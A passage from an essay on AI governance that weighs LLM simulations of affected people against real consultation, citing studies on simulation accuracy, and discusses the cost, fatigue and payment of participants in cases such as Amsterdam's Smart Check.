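The most encouraging result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers first had to find and interview every participant, which developers would like to avoid.

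Later tests were less favourable. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared real people with simulated "twins" in 19 studies. They built the twins from extensive data about each person, yet the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins' answers varied too little and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which is a problem for simulating welfare applicants.

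In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 participants. When they told a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers could be closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members think. One likely reason is that text on the web seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people partly from what sighted people write about them.

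Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and newer ones may well predict better, but this would be hard to verify for affected non-users. To check a simulation of people whom chatbots have described falsely, a researcher would need answers from such people, who are the hardest to find. Some of these people may also have no opinion to predict. The former colleague has never heard of his profile, so any opinion about it that a model attributed to him would be invented.

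Suppose, however, that a simulation correctly predicted that 70% of applicants reject a screening rule, and the developer dropped the rule. The applicants would be better off, and the developer would have learned something true about what they accept. But the applicants would have had no influence, because the decision depended on the model's output and not on anything they did. If they changed their minds, the simulated answers would stay the same until somebody updated the model. They could not raise a point that the prompt left out, or walk away in protest as the Participation Council did. A developer that disliked the result could reword the prompt and run the simulation again.

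Simulation can still be useful before a consultation. A researcher could use it to find confusing questions or list objections the designers overlooked, and then ask real people whether they share those objections.

### Cost, fatigue and payment

Consulting real people costs money and takes up their time. Suppose a job seeker applies to 100 employers and each sends her a 20-minute survey about its screening software. Answering them all would take more than 33 hours. She would probably stop after two or three, and the employers would hear mainly from applicants with time to spare.

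Developers can avoid much of this if whoever makes the value choice consults people once. If 100 employers use the same tool and its maker decides how to score gaps in work histories, the maker can ask a sample of applicants and share the results with every employer. This is harder for products used worldwide. Young notes that methods built on long partnerships with particular communities are difficult to apply to commercial AI, which reaches countless communities. People also tire faster of consultations that change nothing, so an organisation should say beforehand which decisions are still open and report afterwards what it changed.

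The case for paying participants is strong. Park argues that all participation is a form of labour, and that organisations should ask for consent, let people withdraw and offer compensation. The developer's staff and consultants are paid for attending the same meetings. Payment also makes it easier to attend for people who would lose a day's wages or need childcare.

Paying affected people for their time need not be expensive. At a hypothetical rate of €20 an hour, paying 500 welfare applicants for two hours each would cost €20,000, about 4% of what Amsterdam estimates it spent developing Smart Check. Recruiting them and running the sessions would add to the cost, but a survey of that size could have shown how widely applicants shared the Participation Council's objections.

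Payment can distort answers if people fear losing it. Someone who receives a regular fee from a company may hesitate to tell it to abandon a product. Amsterdam could pay members of its Participation Council a monthly allowance, but they still advised the city to stop, so payment doesn't necessarily secure agreement. Organisers can reduce the risk by paying everyone the same amount whatever they say and having an independent body choose participants and distribute the money. They should also make sure that the welfare office won't deduct the fee from participants' benefits.
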